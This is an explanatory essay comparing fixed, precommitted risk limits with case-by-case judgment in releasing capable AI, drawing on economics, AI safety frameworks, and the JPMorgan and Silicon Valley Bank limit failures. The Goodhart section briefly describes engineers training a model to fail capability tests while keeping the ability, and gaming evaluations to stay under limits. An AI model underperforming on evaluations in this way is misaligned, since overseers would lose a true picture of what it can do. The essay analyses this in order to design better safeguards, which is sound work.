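# Precommitted Risk Budgets versus Case-by-Case Judgment in Deploying Capable AI

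## Limits set in advance and decisions made at the time

A company about to deploy a capable AI system must decide whether the system is safe enough to release, who may use it, and what would make the company withdraw it. It can adopt a *fixed limit*, a rule set in advance that states what the company may not exceed and what happens if it does. Or it can rely on *discretion*, deciding each case as it arises with all the information then available. Banks and stock exchanges faced this choice decades before AI companies did, and much of the evidence on how it turns out comes from them.

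### One release, two companies

Suppose a company has a new model ready, and a rival will launch a comparable one next week. The company's safety team has used a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions to test whether the model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A score of 50 percent would be cause for worry. The model scored 46 percent at first, then 53 percent after an engineer rewrote the prompts.

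If the company has a fixed limit, the meeting is short because the company looks up a rule it wrote months ago. Under that rule, if any run reaches 50 percent, the model stays in-house until a filter on biology questions is working and outside testers have failed to get around it. The filter needs three more weeks, so the company launches about two weeks after its rival and loses some customers. It is quite possible that the model was harmless all along, in which case the delay prevented no harm.

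A company using discretion has the same two scores but no rule. The head of safety thinks the second run is the better measurement. The head of product points out that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, and that the rival's model will probably give the same help anyway. Someone suggests launching now with a rougher filter. These points are all sensible, and the executives may well decide better than the rule would have, since whoever wrote it had never seen this model. But they are deciding a week before the rival's launch, and that date influences them even though it is no evidence of what their own model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The formal argument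 for binding oneself depends on whether this sort of pressure worsens more decisions than the extra information improves.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains why test results are often ambiguous. A model that fails a test might pass with different prompts, further training or better tools, and one that passes might have memorised similar questions. Testers also cannot run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, so they substitute easier tasks. Failure on an easier task is reassuring, but success is much weaker evidence of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models to be past a danger level.

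The rule in the example is an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model reaches a given capability, then given safeguards will be in place or work will stop. In Karnofsky's own example, a developer that cannot protect a weapons-capable model from misuse and theft should not deploy it, or even store it. He also suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests show the capability is near. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, or whether they ever will, can accept the same commitment, because it requires little more than testing unless such models are near.

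### Caps, budgets, stages and stopping points

Besides holding a model back, a company can limit a release with an *exposure cap*, a fixed limit on how much can be at risk at once, such as money, users, access or permissions. A bank card's credit limit works this way. The bank need not judge whether each purchase is wise, because the customer (or a thief) can never owe more than, say, $2,000. An AI company might admit only 5,000 users, or let an AI agent open only one customer's files at a time.

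A *risk budget* is a total amount of risk or failure that an organisation allows over a period, and that its activities use up. Penalty points on a driving licence work this way. A driver can get a few for speeding and keep driving, but each offence leaves less room for the next, and a driver who gets too many loses the licence. Points stay until they expire, whereas a credit limit frees up as soon as the customer pays.

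In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to successively larger groups, with a check before each expansion. This differs from a slow launch only if the result of a check can stop the next expansion. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to "trusted partners" and then, on July 9, 2026, to the public. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the limited preview to allow time to assess the model's capabilities.

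A *kill threshold* is a measured level at which the operator stops or withdraws a system without further debate. A household fuse works in a similar way, cutting the power when the current exceeds a certain level, regardless of what is in use. A kill threshold for AI only works if the operator still controls the system. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has posted for anyone to download.

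### What the limit measures

AI companies mostly define their limits by what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, contagious pathogen. A *risk threshold* is a stated likelihood and severity of harm that counts as too much.

The expected harm from weapons misuse is roughly *N* × *p* × *H*, where *N* is the number of people who try, *p* is the chance that the model turns a would-be failure into a success, and *H* is the harm from one success. A capability threshold concerns only *p*, while a risk threshold concerns the whole product, so the same model can pose very different risks depending on who has access to it. If one user in ten million would attempt to build a weapon, a company that opens the model to 100 million people should expect about ten attempts.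 If it opens the same model to 200 vetted laboratories instead, it should expect none.

Aviation regulators limit risk directly by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that AI lacks both the historical data and the well-understood failure modes. Capability is easier to measure and has become the usual basis for thresholds. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a system. It also discusses limits on the computing power used in training, but recommends them at best as a first filter, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

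There is a further choice, which is what to compare the model with. The head of product in the example was appealing to *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, including from competitors' models. This is a fair consideration, and a slippery one. If every company compares its model with whatever is on the market that week, each release makes the next look harmless, and the total can climb a long way without any company adding much. A fixed baseline blocks this. In the version of OpenAI's policy quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns the help a novice gets relative to the tools of 2021. A rival's launch next week changes nothing in that comparison. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

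### Getting past a limit

Someone will eventually want to exceed a limit, and there are different ways to allow it. On a 30-mile-an-hour road, an ambulance may lawfully go faster because the traffic code contains an *escape clause*, a provision written in advance specifying when people may set the rule aside. A police officer who stops a speeding driver and lets him go has granted something like a *waiver*, which is permission to exceed a limit that remains in force. The council may also rewrite the rule by raising the limit to 40, after which driving at 40 is no longer speeding.

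Escape clauses, waivers and rewrites differ in how easily outsiders can scrutinize them. Outsiders can read an escape clause in advance and judge whether it is too wide. A waiver leaves the original limit in place, so the company has a breach to explain, at least if anyone outside hears of it. After a rewrite the company is in compliance, and a critic has to find the old text to see that anything changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recounts, dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A company can have a good reason to rewrite a limit, since one set in 2023 may be wrong about the models of 2026. But a company that finds its rule inconvenient will also publish a new version, so the rewrite alone doesn't show which reason was behind it.

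### A scale, and four questions

Nearly every real arrangement falls somewhere between fixed limits and full discretion. The late-2025 company policies that Bengio and colleagues compared differ in how much they settle in advance. xAI tied its safeguards to scores on public tests, which leaves little to dispute once a model has been scored. NVIDIA graded its models from 1 to 5 and specified who must approve the riskier ones, a business unit leader at grade 4 and an independent committee at grade 5, but left the decision to their judgment. Microsoft described capabilities in words rather than numbers, and gave flexibility as its reason. A company can also commit in writing to deciding later. In a passage from its policy included in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised "ongoing assessments" instead of thresholds for capabilities that might need stronger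 safeguards.

Where an arrangement falls on the scale in practice depends less on its wording than on the people around it. The same four questions help determine its place, whether it belongs to a trading desk, a stock exchange or an AI company.

1. Who sets the limit? A company that would lose money under a strict limit has a reason to choose a loose one.
2. Who measures? In the example, new prompts moved the score from 46 to 53. Had the engineer stopped after the first run, the company would have been under its limit and free to launch.
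3. Who can waive it? An executive whose bonus depends on the launch is a different sort of gatekeeper from a board or a regulator.
4. What does a waiver cost? It might cost a fine, a public explanation, somebody's job, or nothing at all. If it costs nothing, the limit is closer to advice.

Competition affects every decision about whether to keep to a limit, because a rival's launch increases what a developer gives up by keeping to it without changing the downsides of waiving it.

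### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

AI companies write their limits into a *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. The British and South Korean governments then took up the idea. On May 21, 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

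In the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would name thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", assess whether its models had crossed them, and set out what it would do if they had. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This language is strong, but the text is softer in places and sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They need not publish details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided that they say so publicly and give reasons, which amounts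 to advance permission to rewrite it.

Four more companies joined later, making twenty. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that twelve had published a policy by December 2025, more than half of them during that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices. By then, most of a year after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen companies had done what they promised.

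Bengio and colleagues define a safety framework as a set of protocols "typically structured as if-then commitments". The action a company commits to is often weaker than this phrase suggests. All twelve policies that METR examined include deployment safeguards, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six give both kinds of condition, and Cohere's gives neither. All twelve explain how the company may change the policy. Few state their limits as numbers.

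In most cases, the company does the measuring itself. Bengio and colleagues found no standard outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no established pre-release check on a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

Governments have begun to penalize companies for breaking these promises, while initially leaving companies to write them. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (John Bailey, *Regulating the Frontier*, AEI, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further on timing, requiring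 signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Two proposals published on November 18, 2026 would take more of the decision away from the companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contains recommendations that the state set baseline standards, that independent testers check models throughout training and deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what the committee saw as gaps in regulation, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. California's recommendations are not yet law, and under Senate Bill 53 developers still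 write the limits they must obey.

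## When a fixed limit does better than judgment

The best-known argument for deciding in advance comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make the best available choice every time and still end up worse off than one that had bound itself beforehand. The problem is *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

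### The argument from time inconsistency

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, dams and levees are worth paying for. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but nobody will believe it, since everyone knows it will build them once there are families to protect. So people move in, and the army engineers build the dams and levees. A law against building houses there would have avoided the expense.

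The general argument goes like this:

1. The policymaker wants what is best for everyone and knows what each choice will do.
2. Other people act first, and their actions depend on what they expect the policymaker to do later.
3. These people forecast reasonably well. They need not be right every time, so long as they have some idea how the policymaker responds to events.
4. By the time the policymaker chooses, the others have already acted. The policymaker can no longer influence them and simply picks the best response to what they have done.
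5. Nothing holds the policymaker to an earlier promise.

A policymaker who decides case by case therefore leaves out how people acted earlier because they expected the decision. Choosing a binding rule in advance means taking that effect into account. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil", and the argument holds even if nobody is selfish or short-sighted.

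Their main application was inflation, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a simple version. Unemployment is *u* = *u\** − α(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when wages were set, and *u\** is unemployment when that expectation is correct. The government wants unemployment at *ku\**, a little below *u\**, and puts weight γ on avoiding inflation. Once wages are fixed, some extra inflation creates jobs, so the government allows it. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so unemployment stays at *u\** and inflation settles at α(1 − *k*)*u\**/γ.

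Suppose *u\** is 5 percent, the government aims for 4 percent unemployment, α is 1 and γ is 0.5. Inflation is then 2 percent and unemployment is still 5 percent. If the government had bound itself to zero inflation, unemployment would have been the same. A government that cares half as much about inflation gets 4 percent inflation, also with 5 percent unemployment.

### Time inconsistency in a release decision

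In the example of the two companies, the biology filter needed three more weeks, perhaps because the engineers expected the executives to launch on time whatever the tests showed, and so worked on other things. Meanwhile, the sales team may have promised customers a date. By the day of the meeting, a delay has become expensive, and launching with a rougher filter may be the best option left, as in the flood plain example. If the staff had known that the launch would wait for the filter, they would have started on it earlier, and the rule might have caused no delay. Three weeks therefore overstates the delay a limit causes when staff believe it will be enforced.

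The argument doesn't cover everything in a release decision, because step 2 sometimes fails. Kydland and Prescott contrast a game against rational people with a game against nature. Whether a finished model can coach a novice through making a pathogen is a question about nature, and the answer is the same whatever anyone expects the company to do. On that question, time inconsistency gives executives no reason to ignore late evidence. It gives them a reason to bind themselves on matters that other people prepare for, such as launch dates and the safeguards a launch requires. (Rivals prepare too, which turns holding back into a game between companies.)

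Step 1 also rests on an optimistic view of executives whose rival will launch in a week. They may know the right answer and still lean towards launching. Economists use a different model for that problem.

### A cap on a biased decision-maker

Bengt Holmström defined the *delegation problem* in 1977. A principal, such as a company's board, must leave a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) explains that the problem is hard because the principal cannot correct the agent's motives with payments that depend on what the agent does. The principal can only restrict which choices the agent is allowed to make.

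Let θ be the right exposure for a new model, on a scale where 1 means ten million users. Before testing, the board knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The executives learn θ from the tests, but they benefit from launching widely, so they choose θ + *b*, where *b* is their bias. The loss is the square of the difference between the exposure they choose and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

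If the board ignores the tests and fixes exposure at ½, the average loss is the integral of (θ − ½)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or 0.083. If it gives the executives full discretion, they are always wrong by *b* and the loss is *b*².

Now suppose the board sets an exposure cap *c*. The executives choose θ + *b* when that is below *c*, and otherwise choose *c*. The average loss is

*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3

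where the first part comes from the cases in which the executives stay under the cap and the second from the cases in which they hit it. The slope of this function is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. Putting that cap back into the formula gives a loss of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Bias *b* | Loss at a fixed level of ½ | Loss with discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
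| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The cap beats discretion by (4/3)*b*³, whatever the bias. The cap's loss rises with *b* but reaches 1/12 only when *b* is ½, so the cap also beats the fixed level for any bias between 0 and ½. At ½, the executives always choose the cap, so the board would do equally well by setting the level itself. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) uses the same setting as its running example, with the same condition on *b*. It also gives a general rule that the cap should equal the average right decision in the cases where it binds. With a bias of 0.2, the cap of 0.8 binds whenever θ is above 0.6, and the values from 0.6 to 1 average 0.8.

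With that bias, when the right exposure is three million users, the executives choose five million and the cap makes no difference. When it is seven million, they want nine and get eight. When it is ten million, they get eight, which is two million too few, but without a cap they would have been two million over. The best cap does no worse than discretion at any value of θ.

The board also doesn't have to find the exact best cap. With a bias of 0.2, any cap between 0.6 and 1.2 loses less than discretion does. A cap below 0.6 is so strict that the company would do better without one.

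A cap helps less when executives have only a small bias toward launching. Executives with a bias of 0.17 and no cap do about as well as executives with a bias of 0.2 and the best possible cap, so a board may gain more by giving the decision to someone slightly less keen to launch. Kenneth Rogoff similarly argued in 1985 for appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. When the bias is 0.4, however, the board would need replacements with a bias of 0.27 to match the best cap, and it may have no way to identify them.

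### How far the result extends

Economists have found the same pattern of freedom within a range and a firm limit at its edge in more general versions of the problem. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a single person who expects both to learn useful information about their own needs and to be tempted to overspend. The best restriction for this person always includes a minimum level of savings, which amounts to a cap on spending.

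Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, negotiate maximum tariffs rather than exact ones, and sometimes charge less than the maximum. Amador and Bagwell treat the importing government as the biased agent, since only it knows how hard its domestic industry is lobbying, and work out when such a cap is the best agreement available.

This depends on the cap being enforced. If the executives can waive it whenever it would constrain them, the loss goes back to *b*². If they waive it in a random half of those cases, half of the gain disappears.

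The squared loss also penalizes a release that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount. That is hard to accept if a wide release could do permanent damage. If overexposure is penalized four times as heavily as underexposure of the same size, the best cap for a bias of 0.2 falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

The executives in the model also know θ exactly and for free, whereas a real company has to pay for tests. Ball and Gao change this assumption and find that limits can discourage an agent from learning θ, because an agent with little control over the decision gains little from better information. When the bias is small, the best set of permitted choices in their model has a cap and a gap around the decision the agent would make without learning anything. For an AI company, that might mean letting the executives launch to a few thousand users or, with good evidence, to several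 million, but not to the number in between that they would have picked without testing.

### Experts against formulas

In the cap model, the executives have perfect knowledge and only their motives are flawed. Psychologists have tested experts' knowledge by comparing their predictions with those of simple formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises the main meta-analysis, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000.

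The researchers collected 136 studies in which people and a mechanical procedure had predicted the same outcomes, from psychiatric diagnoses and parole violations to bankruptcies. The procedures ranged from statistical models to a cut-off on a single measurement, "perhaps arbitrarily chosen". In most of the studies the experts had all the information used in the procedure and more, and the procedure never used more information than the experts had.

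A study counted as favouring one side if the effect size was at least 0.1, roughly the difference between being right 60 percent of the time and 50 percent. Of the studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about even, and 8 favoured the experts. The eight had nothing obvious in common. The experts' training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula.

A 1943 study shows that extra information can add little to the accuracy of predictions. College counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading their test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades predicted the women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and the men's grades better.

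Applying these results directly to AI releases would be a mistake. In a 1928 Illinois study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess could check his tally of 21 factors against the records of 3,000 parolees, but nobody has comparable records of model releases and the harm that followed each. A company that sets its limit at 50 percent on a troubleshooting test will apply it consistently, but it has no data showing that danger begins at 50 rather than 40 or 70. Grove and Meehl themselves stress that a procedure can be mechanical without being based on statistics.

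Consistency still has some value. Grove and Meehl attribute part of the experts' errors to weighing the same facts differently from one case to the next. The psychiatrists and counsellors in these studies also weren't under pressure from a competitor's imminent launch, as AI developers may be when they decide whether to deploy.

### The broken leg

Even defenders of formulas agree that people should sometimes overrule them. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl imagined an equation that puts the chance of a professor going to the cinema on Friday night at 84 percent. If the researcher then learns that the professor broke his thighbone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, it would be foolish to stick with the equation's prediction.

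People see too many cases as exceptions that justify overruling a formula. Suppose an expert makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, agreeing with the formula on 80 and overruling it on 20. Their scores can differ only on those 20. If the expert is right on 12 of them, the formula is right on the other 8, and the expert finishes four ahead. But in studies comparing experts with formulas, the experts usually finish level or behind. Grove and Meehl conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they overrule a formula.

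They add that some of those disagreements are ordinary inconsistency rather than deliberate overruling, so acting on genuine broken legs may help even if the other errors hide the benefit. They knew of no study that had separated the two. If a study showed such a benefit, they would advise overruling the formula occasionally, but with a high threshold.

The hip cast is convincing because anyone can check it and everyone agrees on what it implies. The same two conditions are useful in a release meeting. If the testers discover that they loaded the wrong model, that counts as a broken leg, and the score is meaningless. The claim that a rival's model will probably give the same help doesn't count, because the executives haven't verified it and would disagree about its implications even if they had.

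### Unforeseen cases and the price of an exception

A company can't list in advance every unusual case that would justify overriding a fixed limit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledges the same problem with simple rules such as a fixed exchange rate, which may do worse than discretion because they leave no room to respond to surprises. Orphanides (1999), then at the Federal Reserve, likewise found that if discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only in certain circumstances.

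In the cap model, a rare case can make the cap do worse than discretion. Suppose the bias is still 0.2 and the cap still 0.8, but in one release out of a hundred the right exposure is 2, or twenty million users. This might happen if the new model repairs a dangerous fault in an older one that twenty million people already use. Under the cap the company reaches eight million of them, for a loss of 1.44. That case raises the average loss to 0.043, compared with 0.040 under discretion, and raising the cap slightly hardly helps.

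Susanne Lohmann proposed a solution in a 1992 paper on central banks. In her model, a government appoints a banker of Rogoff's kind, who cares more about inflation than the public does. The government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times overruling is not worth the penalty, so the banker acts independently. In an extreme shock it would be, and the banker, knowing this, gives way before the government has to act. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero but not so high as to rule out an override. The government then gets low inflation most of the time and a flexible response to extreme shocks.

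The same device works on the cap if the executives can exceed it by accepting a penalty of 0.5, measured on the same scale as their losses. When the right exposure is between 0 and 1, they would gain at most 0.16 by exceeding the cap, so they keep to it. In the exceptional case they would gain 1.96, so they exceed it. The average loss falls to 0.034, even if the penalty itself counts as a loss. Any penalty between 0.16 and 1.96 would lead them to exceed the cap only in the exceptional case.

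A penalty for exceeding the limit works only if it falls on the people who make the decision. If the company pays a fine out of its launch revenue, an executive whose bonus depends on the launch loses very little. Allowing exceptions in return for a penalty also isn't always better than a strict limit. In Amador and Bagwell's trade model, an agreement can require a government to complete wasteful paperwork before charging certain tariffs, but they find conditions under which the best agreement is a simple tariff cap without such exceptions. Whether the exceptions help depends largely on how extreme the exceptional cases are.

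### Targets that distort what they measure

A limit on a measured quantity gives people a reason to change the measurement. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Kydland and Prescott rely on Robert Lucas's related argument that people change their behavior when policy changes, so estimates made under the old policy mislead whoever designs a new one.

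An AI company has many ways to stay under a fixed limit without reducing risk. Its engineers can stop trying new prompts once a test score comes in below the limit. They can train the model to fail the test questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones. If the limit is a cap on users, the company can count a corporate account with 5,000 employees as one user.

In the cap model, some undercounting is tolerable. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, if the company serves two million more people than it counts, the real cap is 1.0 and exactly half of the gain over discretion is lost. At four million uncounted users, the whole gain is lost. So a cap that people game a little is still better than none, and the obvious remedy is to have someone outside the company count the users.

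Gaming a capability test is worse than miscounting users because, if a fixed limit leads engineers to train the model on the test, nobody knows what the model can do, including executives who would have used the result well. This is a drawback of fixed limits, since executives with full discretion have no limit to get under and so have less reason to want a flattering score. A company can reduce the problem with tests its engineers have never seen, but probably can't eliminate it.

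### Rules that their author can rewrite

The argument from time inconsistency works only if the rule is binding, and a company can rewrite its own policy. If it can do so on the morning of the launch, its earlier promise doesn't bind it, and its engineers will expect the rewrite and leave the filter until last.

Kydland and Prescott saw the same weakness in rules for governments. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Two years is too long for an AI company, whose models change much faster, but a 90-day delay would still stop executives from relaxing a limit for an imminent launch. They could relax it for later launches, but they would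 know less about what they stood to gain. Changes that make a limit stricter need no delay.

Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes models in which a central bank keeps inflation low without such a rule, because allowing high inflation once would raise the inflation people expect from then on. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who deals with a long series of agents, and finds that a threshold can be optimal there too when the bias is small. But reputation is a weak restraint on a company that values one launch more than its future credibility, or that can break its limit without outsiders noticing.

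Making a rule harder to abandon can also discourage policymakers from adopting it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) point out in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that the penalty for breaking a commitment grows with its strength, and that this penalty is a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. An AI company that is unsure what its models will look like in two years has the same reason to leave itself a way out. Critics can fairly ask whether a policy is a commitment at all if the company that wrote it can revise it, since the Seoul commitments only require the company to explain the change publicly.

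## Limits met by changing the measurement: JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

A company can get around its own risk limit by changing how it measures the risk while leaving the limit in place. JPMorgan Chase did this in 2012 with a limit on trading risk, and Silicon Valley Bank did it in 2022 with a limit on interest-rate risk. JPMorgan went on to lose about $6.2 billion and Silicon Valley Bank failed, so investigators examined both banks' records in detail.

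### Value at risk

*Value at risk* (VaR) is an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a given period, excluding a small share of very bad outcomes. JPMorgan did much to spread the method by publishing its version in 1994.

A trading desk can estimate its value at risk (VaR) by calculating what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. Suppose the six worst results are losses of $30 million, $14 million, $9 million, $7 million, $6 million and $5 million. The desk would have lost more than $5 million on five days out of 100, so its one-day VaR at 95 percent confidence is $5 million.

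If the worst loss had been $300 million instead of $30 million, the VaR would still be $5 million, because the method counts the bad days but not how bad they are. It also assumes the desk could close its positions within a day. The result depends on which past days the analyst uses and how they convert old price movements into losses on today's positions, so two competent analysts can get different figures for the same portfolio.

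A bank turns VaR into an exposure cap by setting a maximum. If the limit were $8 million, this desk could increase all its positions by 60 percent before reaching it. A desk that exceeds its limit must normally cut its positions or get permission from someone more senior. Permission to exceed JPMorgan's firm-wide VaR limit came from the chief executive and the chief risk officer.

VaR is proportional to position size, so a new model that halves the VaR of a given portfolio has the same effect as doubling the limit.

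### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed a portfolio of around $350 billion, funded by deposits the bank had not lent out. A small CIO team in London also ran the *synthetic credit portfolio*, a collection of contracts whose value rose and fell with the market's view of whether companies would default on their debts. The bank had started it in 2006 and described it as protection against a downturn. Other traders called one member of the team the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The net size of the contracts grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

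At the end of that year the bank's management told the CIO to reduce the amount of capital its positions tied up. The traders estimated that selling positions could cost around $500 million, so they instead bought contracts that would gain when the existing ones lost. This increased the portfolio to $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

The CIO's trades breached the VaR limit early, pushing the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row from January 16. The CIO's risk staff asked for a temporary increase to $140 million until the end of the month, and explained that a better model was on its way, which they expected to cut the CIO's VaR by 44 percent. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, replied "I approve" by email on January 23. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank raised the limit in anticipation of the lower VaR.

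JPMorgan's Model Review Group approved the new model on January 30, and the bank applied it from January 27. The CIO's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything, and it gave them room to buy more.

A year later, the bank's own account, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), described a model that ran on a series of spreadsheets, with someone copying and pasting the data from one to the next by hand. The person who built it had never built a VaR model before. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which made every movement look half as large as it was. If a rate went from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet gave 4/204, or 2.0 percent, instead of 4/102, or 3.9 percent. The task force thought this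 error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not establish when it had entered the spreadsheet.

VaR was one of five measures with limits or warning levels at the CIO, and by the end of March the portfolio had breached all five. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches between January and April. One limit capped how much the CIO would gain or lose if the cost of insuring against default moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. By mid-April the CIO had exceeded it by more than 1,000 percent. Risk staff argued that this measure suited such a portfolio poorly and that the bank should replace it, while the traders kept trading.

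The traders also supplied the prices at which the bank valued the contracts. The usual practice was to take the midpoint between what buyers offered and what sellers asked, but early in 2012 the traders began choosing more favourable prices within that range. By mid-March the difference from the midpoint valuation had reached about $432 million. The favourable prices made the losses look smaller to everyone watching them, including anyone comparing them with the CIO's loss limits.

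The portfolio lost about $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On May 10 the bank announced losses of $2 billion and replaced the new model with the old one. It had told investors in April that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, and now corrected this to $129 million. In July it reduced its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax because it no longer trusted the traders' prices. Losses reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

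### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and took their deposits. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money they had raised from investors, and it put much of this money into long-dated bonds. These paid a fixed return, so their market value would fall if interest rates rose.

Banks measure this danger with the *economic value of equity* (EVE), the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. A typical limit caps how far EVE may fall if interest rates suddenly rise by, say, two percentage points. The size of the fall depends on *duration*, roughly the percentage by which something loses value for each point that rates rise. A bank can calculate a bond's duration, but it has to guess a deposit's because the customer can withdraw the money tomorrow or leave it for ten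 years.

Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $90 million in deposits, leaving $10 million in equity. Its assets have a duration of 4 years, and it assumes its deposits have a duration of 3 years. If rates rise by two percentage points, the assets lose 8 percent, or $8 million. The present value of the deposits falls by 6 percent, or $5.4 million, which benefits the bank because it keeps borrowing at the old, lower rates. Its economic value of equity (EVE) therefore drops by $2.6 million, or 26 percent, which would breach a 20 percent limit.

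Now suppose the bank decides that customers will keep their deposits longer than it had thought, and raises its estimate of their duration from 3 to 3.5. The gain on deposits becomes $6.3 million, EVE drops by only 17 percent, and the bank is back under its limit with the same bonds and customers.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure calls the new assumptions counterintuitive and reports that the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. The bank had hired a consultant to study its deposits, but the Fed considered the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history for estimating how long they would stay. Customers also tend to withdraw deposits sooner when rates rise, because they can earn more elsewhere.

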